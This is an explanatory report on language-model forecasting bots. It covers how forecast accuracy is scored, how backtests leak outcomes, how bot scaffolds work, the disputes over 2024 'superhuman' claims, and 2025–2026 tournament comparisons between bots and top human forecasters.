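# Automated Language-Model Forecasters as a Guide for Decisions During the AI Transition

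## What is being proposed, and how is a forecaster's accuracy scored?

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probability of a future event by weighing news, history and experience, rather than by extrapolating from a series of numbers as a statistical forecaster would. People do it for sport and for money on platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. A few of them, called superforecasters, have consistently ranked among the most accurate in tournaments. Researchers have recently tried to get language models to do the same. An automated forecaster, or bot, is a language-model system that researches a question and gives a probability without human involvement.

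The proposal is that governments, institutions and the public should consult forecasting bots during the AI transition, the period in which AI systems become much more capable and change the economy, government and security. The bots would become part of a society's epistemic infrastructure, the shared tools and institutions it uses to find out what is true or likely. Good human forecasters are scarce and slow, while a bot can answer hundreds of questions in a day, update its answers as the news changes, and build a record that anyone can check against events. Bots are also cheap to run. According to Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), the better prize-winning bots in its fall 2025 tournament spent about $1.40 per question. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) described what they believed to be the first bot to come near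 a human crowd, and already suggested that such systems could "help to inform institutional decision making".

The value of these bots depends on how accurate they are. The claim that a bot is "as accurate as the best humans" is ambiguous unless it specifies which questions, which score and which humans were used.

### Questions that can be scored

A scoreable question needs a date and a test that leaves little room for argument. Halawi and colleagues give the example of whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would achieve liftoff before May 1, 2023. To resolve Yes, the rocket had to leave the launchpad intact and under its own power before 11:59 pm Eastern Time on April 30. The question opened on April 17 and resolved Yes on April 20, when the rocket flew. Nobody can score a forecaster's answer to "Will AI transform the economy soon?" because the question has neither a date nor a test.

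Questions of the form "will X happen by this date?" can resolve early only as Yes, so early scores favor forecasters who overestimate the chance of Yes. Metaculus gives the example of 100 ten-year questions, each with a 20% chance of resolving Yes. After one year, about two have resolved, both Yes, and a forecaster who said 50% on every question is ahead of one who correctly said 20%. Scoring each question only when its scheduled date arrives avoids this bias.

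### The Brier score

The usual score for yes/no questions is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who says 50% to everything scores exactly 0.25, so 0.25 is the benchmark for an unskilled forecaster.

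Because the penalty is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, a forecaster minimizes its expected penalty by reporting its actual estimate. Suppose the true chance of an event is 70%. A forecast of 70% is penalized 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, which averages 0.21. A forecast of 90% is penalized 0.01 or 0.81, which averages 0.25. In general, if the true chance is p and the forecast is f, the average penalty is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term reflects the uncertainty of the event and doesn't depend on the forecast, while the second is zero only when f equals p.

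Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper, and some sensible-looking rules lack it. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule under which a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, a forecaster who honestly reports 17% earns 0.72 points on average under that rule, while one who believes 17% but reports 5% earns 0.80.

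Because of the p(1 − p) term, a forecaster who knows the true chances and nothing more will average 0.25 on coin-flip questions and 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance, so a Brier score means little unless the reader knows which questions were asked. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question set that is half coin flips and half 5% events. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no skill on the coin flips scores about 0.125. Another who has no insight into the rare events, but enough skill on the coin flips to lower that part of the score from 0.25 to 0.15, scores about 0.10. The second forecaster gets the better score, even though the first would be more useful to someone mainly worried about rare and severe events.

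One partial remedy is to adjust scores for difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that supplies many of the best-known comparisons between bots and humans. ForecastBench now reports a difficulty-adjusted Brier Index. According to the research group Epoch AI, the index runs from 0% to 100%, higher is better, and an uninformed guess gets 50%.

### Metaculus's peer and head-to-head scores

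Metaculus instead uses a log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect forecast scores 0 and all others score below 0. This rule is also proper, but it penalizes overconfidence much more heavily than the Brier score does. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it does not. Under the Brier score, the same change only increases the penalty from 0.980 to 0.998 when the event does not happen. Metaculus chose log scores because it wants to forecast rare, consequential events, where the difference between one in a hundred and one in a thousand matters.

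A forecaster's peer score on a question is 100 times the average difference between their log score and each other participant's. The peer scores of all participants on a question add up to zero. The head-to-head score is a peer score with only two participants, usually a team of bots and a team of humans. Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans?* gives the bot team's score for an event that happens as 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ human team's probability).

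If the bots gave an event a 60% chance, the humans gave it 70%, and it happened, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.7), or about −15. If it didn't happen, they score 100 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.3), or about +29. An average of −10 over many questions means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about nine tenths of the probability the humans gave it. Metaculus mostly reports the "spot" version of these scores, which counts only the forecast standing at one set moment, so updating a forecast after that moment doesn't improve its score.

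### Which humans?

The lowest standard of comparison is the general public. For *ForecastBench*, Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) surveyed ordinary people and superforecasters on the same 200 questions and took each group's median answer. According to *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report on a bot from the investment firm Bridgewater, an average of 49 members of the public and eight superforecasters answered each question. On the resolved forecasts that Alur and colleagues scored, the public's median forecast had a Brier score of 0.145 and the superforecasters' median forecast had a score of 0.111.

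Both of those figures describe groups. A median cancels out much of the individual error, so a bot that ties with the public median is probably considerably more accurate than the typical member of the public. A group's score also depends on how its answers are combined. Using the mean of the public's answers instead of the median worsens their score to 0.159, a change 40% as large as the gap between the public and the superforecasters.

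The next comparison is with the crowd forecast, which is either a platform's combination of forecasts from everyone who chose to take part or the price in a prediction market. Participants often have money or reputation at stake. Halawi and colleagues cite a Metaculus analysis in which the combination of all forecasters consistently beat combinations of only the best five, ten or thirty, so the crowd is hard to beat. On the 76 ForecastBench questions that come from markets, Alur and colleagues report scores of 0.104 for the public median, 0.097 for the market price and 0.074 for the superforecaster median, though with so few questions these give only a rough idea of the gaps between them.

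The strongest human forecasters used for comparison are superforecasters and Metaculus's Pro forecasters, people with strong records whom the platform selects and pays as its human benchmark. How hard they are to beat depends on whether the bot faced one of them or a team. Metaculus takes the median of ten Pros on each yes/no question, and that median is harder to beat than most of the ten individually. Metaculus usually combines bots too. It picks the best ones using questions the Pros did not answer, then takes their median. The result measures the accuracy of a group of bots, which may be better than any single system a ministry could buy.

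Human baselines also become outdated. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and that comparisons with newer models rely on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable over time. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, written for the forecasting company Good Judgment, Hatch objects that today's models are answering completely different questions from the ones the superforecasters saw.

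### Backtests, live tests and leakage

In a live test, bots record their forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. Paleka and colleagues call this the gold standard, but the outcome can take months or years to arrive, and by then the model may be obsolete.

In a backtest, the tester takes questions that resolved after the model's training data ended, lets the model read only news from before a chosen past date, and scores the answer immediately because the outcome is already known. Halawi and colleagues did this at up to five simulated dates per question, concentrated near the question's opening. The method works only if no information about the outcome reaches the model. Researchers call it leakage when such information gets through, which can happen in several ways.

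One is training. Developers publish a cutoff date for a model's knowledge, but they mean it as guidance for users and do not guarantee it. Paleka and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023, told it that its cutoff was November, and got a description of the meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on November 15. (They allow that the model might have guessed the date from earlier reports.)

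Search can also leak later information. Web pages change after publication but keep their old dates. A search for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, restricted to January through September 2024, returned a page mentioning its Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. Even correctly dated pages can hint at later events, because today's search engine ranks them. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only with COVID-19.

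The choice of test questions can also give away answers. For example, someone might have asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a tester scores a bot on that question in 2025, the answer must be No, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and only her death could have settled the question sooner. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset gave away their answers by resolving early in this way.

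It is hard to estimate how much leakage inflates scores. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of their search results contained leaks, but even one can reveal the answer to a question. A common check is whether a model does better on events from before its cutoff than on later ones. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) argues that this check cannot separate leakage from recency, because a model with no leaked outcomes can still do better on older questions if its general knowledge is fresher for that period. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits a model's stated reasons into individual claims, dates each one, and finds substantial leakage in both ordinary prompting and unfiltered search. A backtest can still be useful for comparing two versions of the same bot, but a narrow backtest win over humans is much weaker evidence that the bot forecasts better.

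Live tests rule out leaked outcomes, but a bot can still copy human forecasts, so Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots. ForecastBench is more vulnerable to copying because it scores forecasts on unresolved market questions against the previous day's crowd forecast. Paleka and colleagues point out that a bot that just looked up the market price would score extremely well by that measure.

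### Platt scaling

Many bots apply a statistical correction to their probability before submitting it, because language models tend to hedge. Alur and colleagues describe models giving 60% to events with a true probability of around 85%, and suspect that training on human feedback is the cause.

Platt scaling converts a probability p into log odds, L = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), replaces L with aL + b, and converts the result back into a probability. A value of a above 1 pushes forecasts away from 50%, and b shifts all of them up or down. With a = √3 and b = 0, a forecast of 60% becomes 67%, 80% becomes 92%, and 50% stays at 50%. Developers usually fit a and b to past forecasts with known outcomes, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) does.

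This improves calibration (about 70% of the events a forecaster puts at 70% should happen), but it adds no knowledge about any particular event. As long as a is positive, it also leaves the ranking of events from least to most likely unchanged. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a forecaster who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone predict which cardinal will be chosen.

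Platt scaling can improve accuracy, but it doesn't always. Metaculus found that it improved its bots' Brier scores on yes/no questions by 0.016 on average. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), Platt scaling with a fixed a = √3 made the score slightly worse (0.154 against 0.152), presumably because those forecasts were not hedged enough to need moving so far toward 0 or 1.

Correcting forecasts with Platt scaling can also change whether a bot outscores humans. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety announced a "superhuman" bot after a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions. By Metaculus's account, the bot scored 0.0934 and the human crowd scored 0.0952, where lower is better. Without Platt scaling, the bot scored 0.0999, which is worse than the crowd. Nobody had applied the same correction to the crowd's forecasts.

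### Why a few dozen questions settle little

Even with a clean live test and an agreed baseline, luck affects scores more than most people expect. Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* uses simulations to compare a perfect forecaster, who always reports the true probability, with imperfect ones. An opponent whose forecasts were off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the perfect forecaster about 24% of the time over 50 questions. With 100 questions, a standard significance test detected a fairly large difference in skill less than half the time. A season of the Metaculus Cup, where top humans and bots compete directly, has about 50 questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

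One reader of the simulation asked whether a difference matters if 100 questions aren't enough to detect it. The author replied that being consistently off by about ten points does matter, and that even a gap of that size is hard to detect. That seems right for a government choosing which forecaster to rely on.

Real tournaments are worse than the simulation because their questions are often related. Metaculus once asked which of 15 countries would confirm cases of a strain of mpox. If the virus spreads, many answers will be Yes together, so the 15 questions carry much less information than 15 unrelated ones. Metaculus responded by giving related questions less weight, so that three variants of one question count as 1.5 questions.

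When many forecasters compete, luck can also produce a high score. If 100 people each toss a fair coin five times, about three will get five heads, and the best of 100 mediocre bots will likewise look impressive. Paleka and colleagues add that an entrant who mainly wants to come first has a reason to gamble, for instance by assuming one result in a coming election and adjusting every other forecast to fit. That entrant will do terribly and go unnoticed half the time, but may rank first the other half.

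For these reasons, Metaculus publishes each head-to-head score with a confidence interval, a range of true differences that fit the data. If the whole interval lies below zero, the humans were better. If it includes zero, the test does not show which side was better, which Metaculus distinguishes from a tie.

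## How does a language-model forecaster work, and what did the first studies show?

Most forecasting bots consist of an ordinary language model and a scaffold, the program around the model that makes it search for news, reason in steps and combine several forecasts. Halawi and colleagues tested 14 models from 2023 without a scaffold or any news, and most did about as badly as, or worse than, someone who answers 50% to every question. The best, a version of GPT-4, had a Brier score of 0.208, where lower is better, while the human crowd scored 0.149. Halawi and colleagues then built a scaffold to close that gap, and many later bots follow the same outline.

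### From question to probability

The scaffold first has GPT-4 write search queries from two prompts. One asks for queries directly, and the other asks the model to break the question into sub-questions before writing them. For a question about an election, the direct prompt leads to searches for polls, while the sub-questions also lead to searches about campaign finances and the economy. The scaffold then sends all the queries to two news services and takes the top ten articles from the permitted dates for each query.

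Many of these articles are irrelevant, so a cheaper model, GPT-3.5, rates each one's relevance from 1 to 6 based on its title and first 250 words. The program discards anything rated 3 or lower. GPT-3.5 then condenses each remaining article to at most 100 words, and the 15 most relevant summaries go to the forecasting model.

Halawi and colleagues prompt GPT-4 to restate the question, list reasons why the answer might be No and then reasons why it might be Yes, and rate the strength of each. GPT-4 weighs these reasons and gives an initial probability. Before giving its final answer, it considers whether that probability is too confident or not confident enough, and how often similar events have happened in the past (the base rate). The researchers chose this prompt from 15 candidates by comparing the prompts' scores on a separate set of validation questions.

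The scaffold collects six forecasts for each question, three from GPT-4 with different prompts and three from a version of GPT-4 that Halawi and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further on selected examples). The final answer is a trimmed mean, an average that discounts the most extreme forecasts.

To get examples for fine-tuning, Halawi and colleagues ran the scaffold on older questions with known outcomes, varying the articles, the prompt and the model, and kept only the forecasts that scored better than the crowd's. This could easily have taught the model to be overconfident, because when an event happened, a forecast of 99% scored better than a crowd forecast of 70%, even if nothing in the news justified 99%. They therefore discarded any forecast more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's, and trained the model to give the average of its own probability and the crowd's. Of 73,632 forecasts,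 13,253 passed, and the budget limited training to the most recent 6,000.

### How close it came

Halawi and colleagues collected 48,754 questions from five forecasting platforms and cut them down to 5,516 clear yes/no questions that had attracted enough forecasters. They tested the bot on 914 of these, which all opened in June 2023 or later. The training and validation questions had all resolved before then. They also removed parts of the scaffold to see what each part contributed.

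| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0.208 |
| Scaffold without news or fine-tuning | 0.206 |
| Scaffold with news, without fine-tuning | 0.186 |
| Full bot | 0.179 |
| Human crowd | 0.149 |
| Weighted average of full bot and crowd | 0.146 |

The bot closed about half the gap between GPT-4 and the crowd. Most of the improvement came from the news and some from fine-tuning. The elaborate prompts and the averaging helped very little without the news.

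The last row may matter most to an institution that already has a crowd forecast. Combining the two forecasts, with four times as much weight on the crowd's as on the bot's, scored slightly better than the crowd alone, though the improvement is about the size of the statistical error. A bot that is less accurate than a crowd can still improve the crowd's forecast if the two make different mistakes.

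### Choosing when to forecast

Halawi and colleagues also reported that their bot beat the crowd when it could choose which forecasts to make. On the validation questions, it had done best relative to the crowd when the crowd was unsure (between 30% and 70%), when the question had opened recently, and when the search found at least five relevant articles. The bot hedged and rarely gave very low probabilities. Hedging hurts accuracy little when an event is uncertain, but a lot once the news has made the outcome almost certain.

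On test forecasts that met all three conditions, 22% of the total, the bot scored 0.240 and the crowd scored 0.247. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so although the bot beat the crowd, neither showed much skill on these questions. When the crowd was unsure, the bot's lead also fell from 0.047 on the validation questions to 0.002 on the test questions. Halawi and colleagues call the result under all three conditions significant because the lead exceeds 1.5 standard errors. The usual threshold is about two, and they acknowledge that their standard errors are probably too small.

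Selection also limits where the bot is useful. The crowd stayed clearly ahead when questions were selected only for early forecasts or only for plentiful articles. The user therefore has to know that the crowd is unsure before relying on the bot, and cannot know this for a question that no crowd has considered.

### FutureSearch's critique of four papers

Halawi and colleagues' paper was one of four in 2024 that claimed roughly human-level forecasting or better. That September, FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* criticized all four. FutureSearch builds forecasting bots and other tools for quantitative reasoning, and it declared a conflict of interest because much of its own work would be obsolete if a simple wrapper around a language model could forecast at a superhuman level.

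FutureSearch called Halawi and colleagues' paper by far the best of the four, but thought its title and conclusions could mislead. It objected that Halawi and colleagues described a lead of more than 0.02 over an unskilled guesser as "a large margin", yet said their bot was near the crowd when it was 0.03 behind. The complaint seems fair. The scaffold's entire improvement over GPT-4 alone was also about 0.03, so it is hard to treat that improvement as important and the gap to the crowd as minor.

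The other three papers had more serious problems. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger and colleagues took the median forecast of 12 language models and concluded that it was statistically no different from a human crowd's. FutureSearch pointed out that nine of the 12 models had no internet access and that the study used only 31 questions. The test of equivalence was also very lenient, because it treated two groups as equally good if their Brier scores differed by no more than 0.081. The human crowd scored 0.19, so a score as bad as 0.271 would have counted as equal to it, and someone who answered 50% to every question would have scored 0.25.

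Hsieh and colleagues, in *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting*, compared their bot with prices on the prediction market Manifold. They chose questions due to resolve within two weeks, and FutureSearch suspected that many of these had few traders. It also cited a 2023 comparison in which Metaculus forecasters did noticeably better than Manifold on the same questions. The comparison was still less fair because Hsieh and colleagues recorded the market prices on April 15, 2024, but ran the bot at an unspecified later date and relied on Google's unreliable date filter to hide newer articles. On a two-week question, a few days of extra news can make a large difference. FutureSearch also found that a published example of the bot's reasoning used a base rate and a simulation built on invented figures, because the search had found no relevant data.

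Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) at the Center for AI Safety made the boldest claim. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, they argued that their bot, FiveThirtyNine, was superhuman because it matched a crowd, and crowds are mostly superhuman forecasters. This is the bot whose narrow win over the crowd on 177 questions depended on Platt scaling. It was much simpler than Halawi and colleagues' system, using GPT-4o without fine-tuning to search for articles, weigh reasons for and against, and correct for the negativity and sensationalism of news.

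Halawi ran FiveThirtyNine's code on 324 other questions that had opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd scored 0.141, according to comments on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the announcement's version on the forum LessWrong. Halawi also found that GPT-4o could name the Speaker of the US House elected in late October 2023, although the developers had assumed that its knowledge cutoff was that month. One commenter wanted independent confirmation before accepting the replication, which was reasonable because Halawi had posted it informally and had built a competing system. Another critic had accused the developers of ignoring articles updated after publication. After looking at the code, the critic conceded that it did try to check for updates, but still doubted that the check would catch every leak.

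Some of FiveThirtyNine's answers were logically impossible. One user asked whether Iran would possess a nuclear weapon and got 35% for "before 2030" but 30% for "before 2040", even though any weapon Iran had before 2030 would also count for the later date. The bot also gave a 15% chance that two California teams would reach the 2025 NBA finals, which can't happen because all the California teams play in the Western Conference, and each conference sends only one team. An average score over 177 questions can obscure errors like these, but they matter to someone who needs a single answer.

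Phan and colleagues had said in the announcement that "superhuman" meant roughly as accurate as a crowd, not better than people in every respect. They compared the bot to image classifiers that researchers call superhuman on a standard test even though doctored images can fool them. Hendrycks, who leads the center, and one of his co-authors on the report defended the claim after the criticism. A member of the Metaculus team offered to pay the bot's running costs if the developers entered it in a live tournament.

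This dispute is partly about what "superhuman" should mean. FutureSearch proposed that, to count as superhuman, a bot should have to beat the crowd consistently on a large random sample of questions from a good platform. A commenter called that standard unfairly high, because the crowd itself outperforms nearly every individual. FutureSearch replied that a few people do forecast about as well as the crowd, and that the papers themselves had compared their bots with the crowd. It estimated that the bots of 2024 could beat average and even experienced human forecasters, but that none was likely to be close to the crowd or to the top 2% of Metaculus forecasters.

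### What later scaffolds changed

FutureSearch argued that good forecasting needed much better search and a lot of engineering, both of which it sells. Later evidence mostly supports the claim about search. Halawi and colleagues' scaffold chose its queries before the model had read anything. In the AIA Forecaster, the Bridgewater bot that Alur and colleagues describe, the model reads the first results, decides what to look for next and searches again, a process developers call agentic search. In a backtest on 498 ForecastBench questions, the bot scored 0.123 without search, 0.117 with queries fixed in advance and 0.114 with agentic search. The difference was much larger in a live test on 64 prediction-market questions. The bot scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, which is far worse than answering 50% every time.

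Forecasting the same question several times also helps, because the same model can give quite different answers each time. The AIA Forecaster has ten agents research each question independently. A single forecast scored 0.118 on average, and the mean of ten scored 0.114. Asking a language model to read all ten and pick the best one gave a worse score (0.119) than averaging them. A "supervisor" model did better, scoring 0.1125. It looked for points where the agents disagreed, ran new searches to settle them, and replaced the average only when it was highly confident in the change.

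The largest gain after search came from recalibration. Platt scaling improved the averaged forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076, which moved the bot from slightly behind the superforecasters' 0.1110 to slightly ahead, though its lead was too small to be statistically meaningful. FutureSearch had asked whether FiveThirtyNine would still beat humans if the human forecasts got the same correction. Alur and colleagues ran this test with their own bot, and it stayed ahead even when they chose the adjustment that most helped the superforecasters.

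This is better evidence than the 2024 papers offered, but it comes from a backtest. To check for leakage, Alur and colleagues had a language model flag suspicious search results, and found that removing the flagged material barely changed the score. However, when they checked 502 results by hand, they found that the language model had missed 9 of the 25 real leaks, so some leaked information probably remained. They also report that one of OpenAI's open-weight models seemed to outperform every other model they tried on a harder set of questions, until they found that 17% of its news queries had returned information from after the forecast date.

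That harder set consisted of 322 questions about politics, economics and technology from a busy prediction market, each asked at five different dates. The full bot scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111. Combining them gave 0.106, so once again the bot was more useful as an addition to human forecasts than as a replacement. Seeing the market price also improved the bot's own forecasts, though that help is only available for questions people are betting on. On the ForecastBench questions that came from markets, the bot scored 0.075 with the price and 0.085 without it.

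Some developers now combine models from different companies because repeated runs of the same model are likely to share mistakes. Metaculus reports that the forecasting company Mantic got its best experimental results by combining Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and a fine-tuned open-weight model, though it had not used that mix in live forecasting. The maker of a leading open-source bot added Grok because Grok's forecasts were less correlated with those of the other models.

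Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. In its fall 2025 tournament, the five best scaffolded bots beat simple versions of the same model by 5 to 11 peer-score points per question, and new models were improving by about 0.9 points a month. The estimate may overstate the benefit of a typical scaffold, because the top five bots in any tournament probably owe part of their scores to luck.

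The choice of model can matter more than the scaffold. In the first four tournaments that Metaculus analyzed, simple bots that used a single prompt and a leading model finished in the top five, which counts against FutureSearch's emphasis on engineering. In a survey of 39 bot makers, prizewinners' bots called a language model about 28 times per question, compared with about 7 times for the others, though the survey can't show whether the extra calls caused the better results. The hours people spent on development were almost unrelated to their scores.

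### A question about colds

By 2026 FutureSearch was selling forecasts from its own bot. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, tried it with free access from the company. Some philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections, and Alexander asked how likely the rate of colds in the United States was to halve by 2040. Within two minutes the bot had started three subagents and read 16 websites. After five minutes and $8 in credits, it returned a probability of 7%, citing 212 sources. Its reasons were that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that the project's schedule left little time for trials and approval, and that few people would regularly use a nasal spray to prevent a mild illness.

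Alexander then put the question to a bot from another company, Preseen, which answered 8.8%. A human superforecaster said 5% to 10%, depending on how one read the ambiguous wording.

These answers are close together, but all three could be wrong in the same way, because the two bots may rely on similar models and the same articles, and the superforecaster may have reasoned from the same public facts. It will also be hard to judge this one forecast by its outcome. If colds don't halve by 2040, that will be consistent with 7%, but also with 1% or 20%. The question may even be impossible to score because the United States does not routinely count colds, as stated in the bot's explanation.

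## Do automated forecasters now match the best human forecasters?

The best bots roughly equal the best human forecasters on short-term questions, but there is much less evidence that they beat them. Alexander (2026) made a broader claim in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, such as who will win the next election.

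### Ten bots against ten Pros

The most direct evidence comes from the bot tournaments Metaculus has run since 2024, first called AI Benchmarking and now FutureEval. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions in early 2026. One question asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and another asked whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before March 15.

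Ten Pro forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, which Metaculus picked more or less at random. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots forecast during the last hour and a half of those three days and could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten bots for its team by their results on the other 198 questions, because choosing them by their results on the shared 99 would have favored bots that got lucky on the questions that decided the match.

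The table gives the bot team's average head-to-head score for each season in which Pros took part. A negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6 (worked out from the p-value) |

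The bots probably improved over the first year. A simple bot running GPT-4o placed fourth in the first tournament and 82nd of 96 in the fourth, as better models entered. But the bots' scores showed no clear improvement, and the intervals were so wide that a constant true score of −15 would have fit all four seasons. In its analysis of the fourth tournament, Metaculus suggested that the Pros had improved too, by learning to work as a team, and that the numeric and multiple-choice questions it introduced in 2025 were hard for bots.

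The gap then nearly closed. In Q2 2025, the probability the bot team gave to the actual outcome was typically about 82% of the probability the Pros gave it. In spring 2026, it was about 99%. An easier mix of question types explains little of this change. Multiple-choice questions, the bots' weakest type, made up a smaller share of the spring tournament, but applying the spring mix to the bots' 2025 results only raises their score from −20.0 to about −18.7.

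The spring data are compatible with anything from a true lead of 2 points for the bots to one of almost 5 points for the Pros. A 5-point lead would be about as large as the gain from the weakest of the top scaffolds in Metaculus's earlier comparison, so it is too early to call the last two seasons a tie. To show that two teams are equally good for practical purposes, someone has to decide beforehand on the largest gap that would not matter, then collect enough questions for the whole interval to fit within that gap in either direction.

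The summer result looks even closer, but it is less informative. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935, meaning two equally good teams would show a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time. The interval implied by that p-value is much wider than in spring, so the summer data are consistent with a larger true gap in either direction. The change from spring to summer could also easily be due to luck (p = 0.784).

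Results also varied by question. In spring the Pros had the better score on 64% of questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots trailed on yes/no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02) and led on numeric ones (+3.47). These are small samples, and there are further reasons to doubt the numeric lead. Some bot makers had inflated their numeric scores by putting all their probability on whole numbers, which is much easier for a program than for a person entering forecasts on a screen. Metaculus changed the format of such questions when it noticed. It also rejects the worst numeric forecasts, so bots avoid the penalty for them.

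### One bot or one Pro

Single bots do worse than teams of bots. In spring the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. When Metaculus ranked bots and Pros individually on the shared questions, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, down from all ten in Q2 2025. By summer 2026, Wilson reports, only four Pros beat every bot, though Pros still took six of the top ten places.

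Luck affects these individual rankings more than it affects the team comparison. The Pros also weren't working entirely independently. Each of the ten could read the others' forecasts and comments before settling on a number, an advantage no bot had.

Adding more bots helps only up to a point. A team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08, so a government that polled every available bot would do much worse than one that knew which ten to ask. Putting a question to a leading model isn't enough either. Metaculus's own bots, most of which run one fixed prompt on different models, all missed the top ten for the first time in spring 2026, when the best of them came 18th.

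### The Metaculus Cup

The most widely noticed results come from the Metaculus Cup, a looser contest in which people and bots share one leaderboard. Humans took the first two places in the spring 2026 Cup and Preseen's bot came third, according to Astral Codex Ten. On August 20, with the summer Cup still under way, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, the best human had 621, and bots held five of the top ten places.

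Those standings are from de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). A year earlier, he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks they are close. He works with Preseen, but he is cautious about the Cup results, comparing them to those of exhibition matches.

Rankings in the Cup depend heavily on how many questions entrants answer. One of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring Cup, which put it in the top 3%. But Metaculus points out that only 54 entrants had answered more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot was also 33rd among those 54.

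### What ForecastBench measures

ForecastBench is larger than the Metaculus tournaments, but its comparison with humans is less direct. It issues 500 yes/no questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from public data. One example, from Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, is whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a certain world record a month later. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. One example is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

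The superforecasters last took part in July 2024 and newer bots have answered different questions, so ForecastBench adjusts each score for difficulty. On a market question, it compares the forecaster's Brier score with that of the market price. On a dataset question, it estimates the difficulty from how other forecasters did. The overall score gives the two question types equal weight, but the superforecasters' record contains 57 resolved market questions and 521 resolved dataset questions, so each market question counts about nine times as much as a dataset question.

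In 2025 the best model, GPT-4.5, had an adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). Bastani and colleagues extrapolated the trend and expected models to match superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems had probably already done so.

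The institute tested whether the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, differed in accuracy from the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41, so a difference of that size would not be unusual between equally good forecasters. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values around 0.15, which are also too high to show a difference. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which the institute considers the better test of human-like judgment because many concern one-off events. The institute said the results fit parity better than they fit the bots being more accurate.

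### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* appeared later that month. The company sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but readers can check its objections against other evidence.

The bots are compared with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating. Good Judgment's forecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and the company cites randomized trials in which teams consistently beat individuals.

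This is a good objection to ForecastBench but a much weaker one to the Metaculus results, where the Pros answered the same questions as the bots at the same time, could talk to each other, and still came out only slightly ahead. Neither test covers months of updating on a long-running question, where Good Judgment thinks its forecasters have an advantage. The company also cited Metaculus's statement that Pros had led every season "by a large margin". That was a fair description of 2024 and 2025, but it no longer holds for the 2026 seasons.

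The institute promised a new round of superforecaster predictions for fall 2026. Alexander's November 19 article still cited the July comparison, although he had recently spoken to people at the institute. Good Judgment expects that the same problem would eventually return if the new round were run the same way. That seems too pessimistic, because even one round on shared questions would remove the need to extrapolate across two years.

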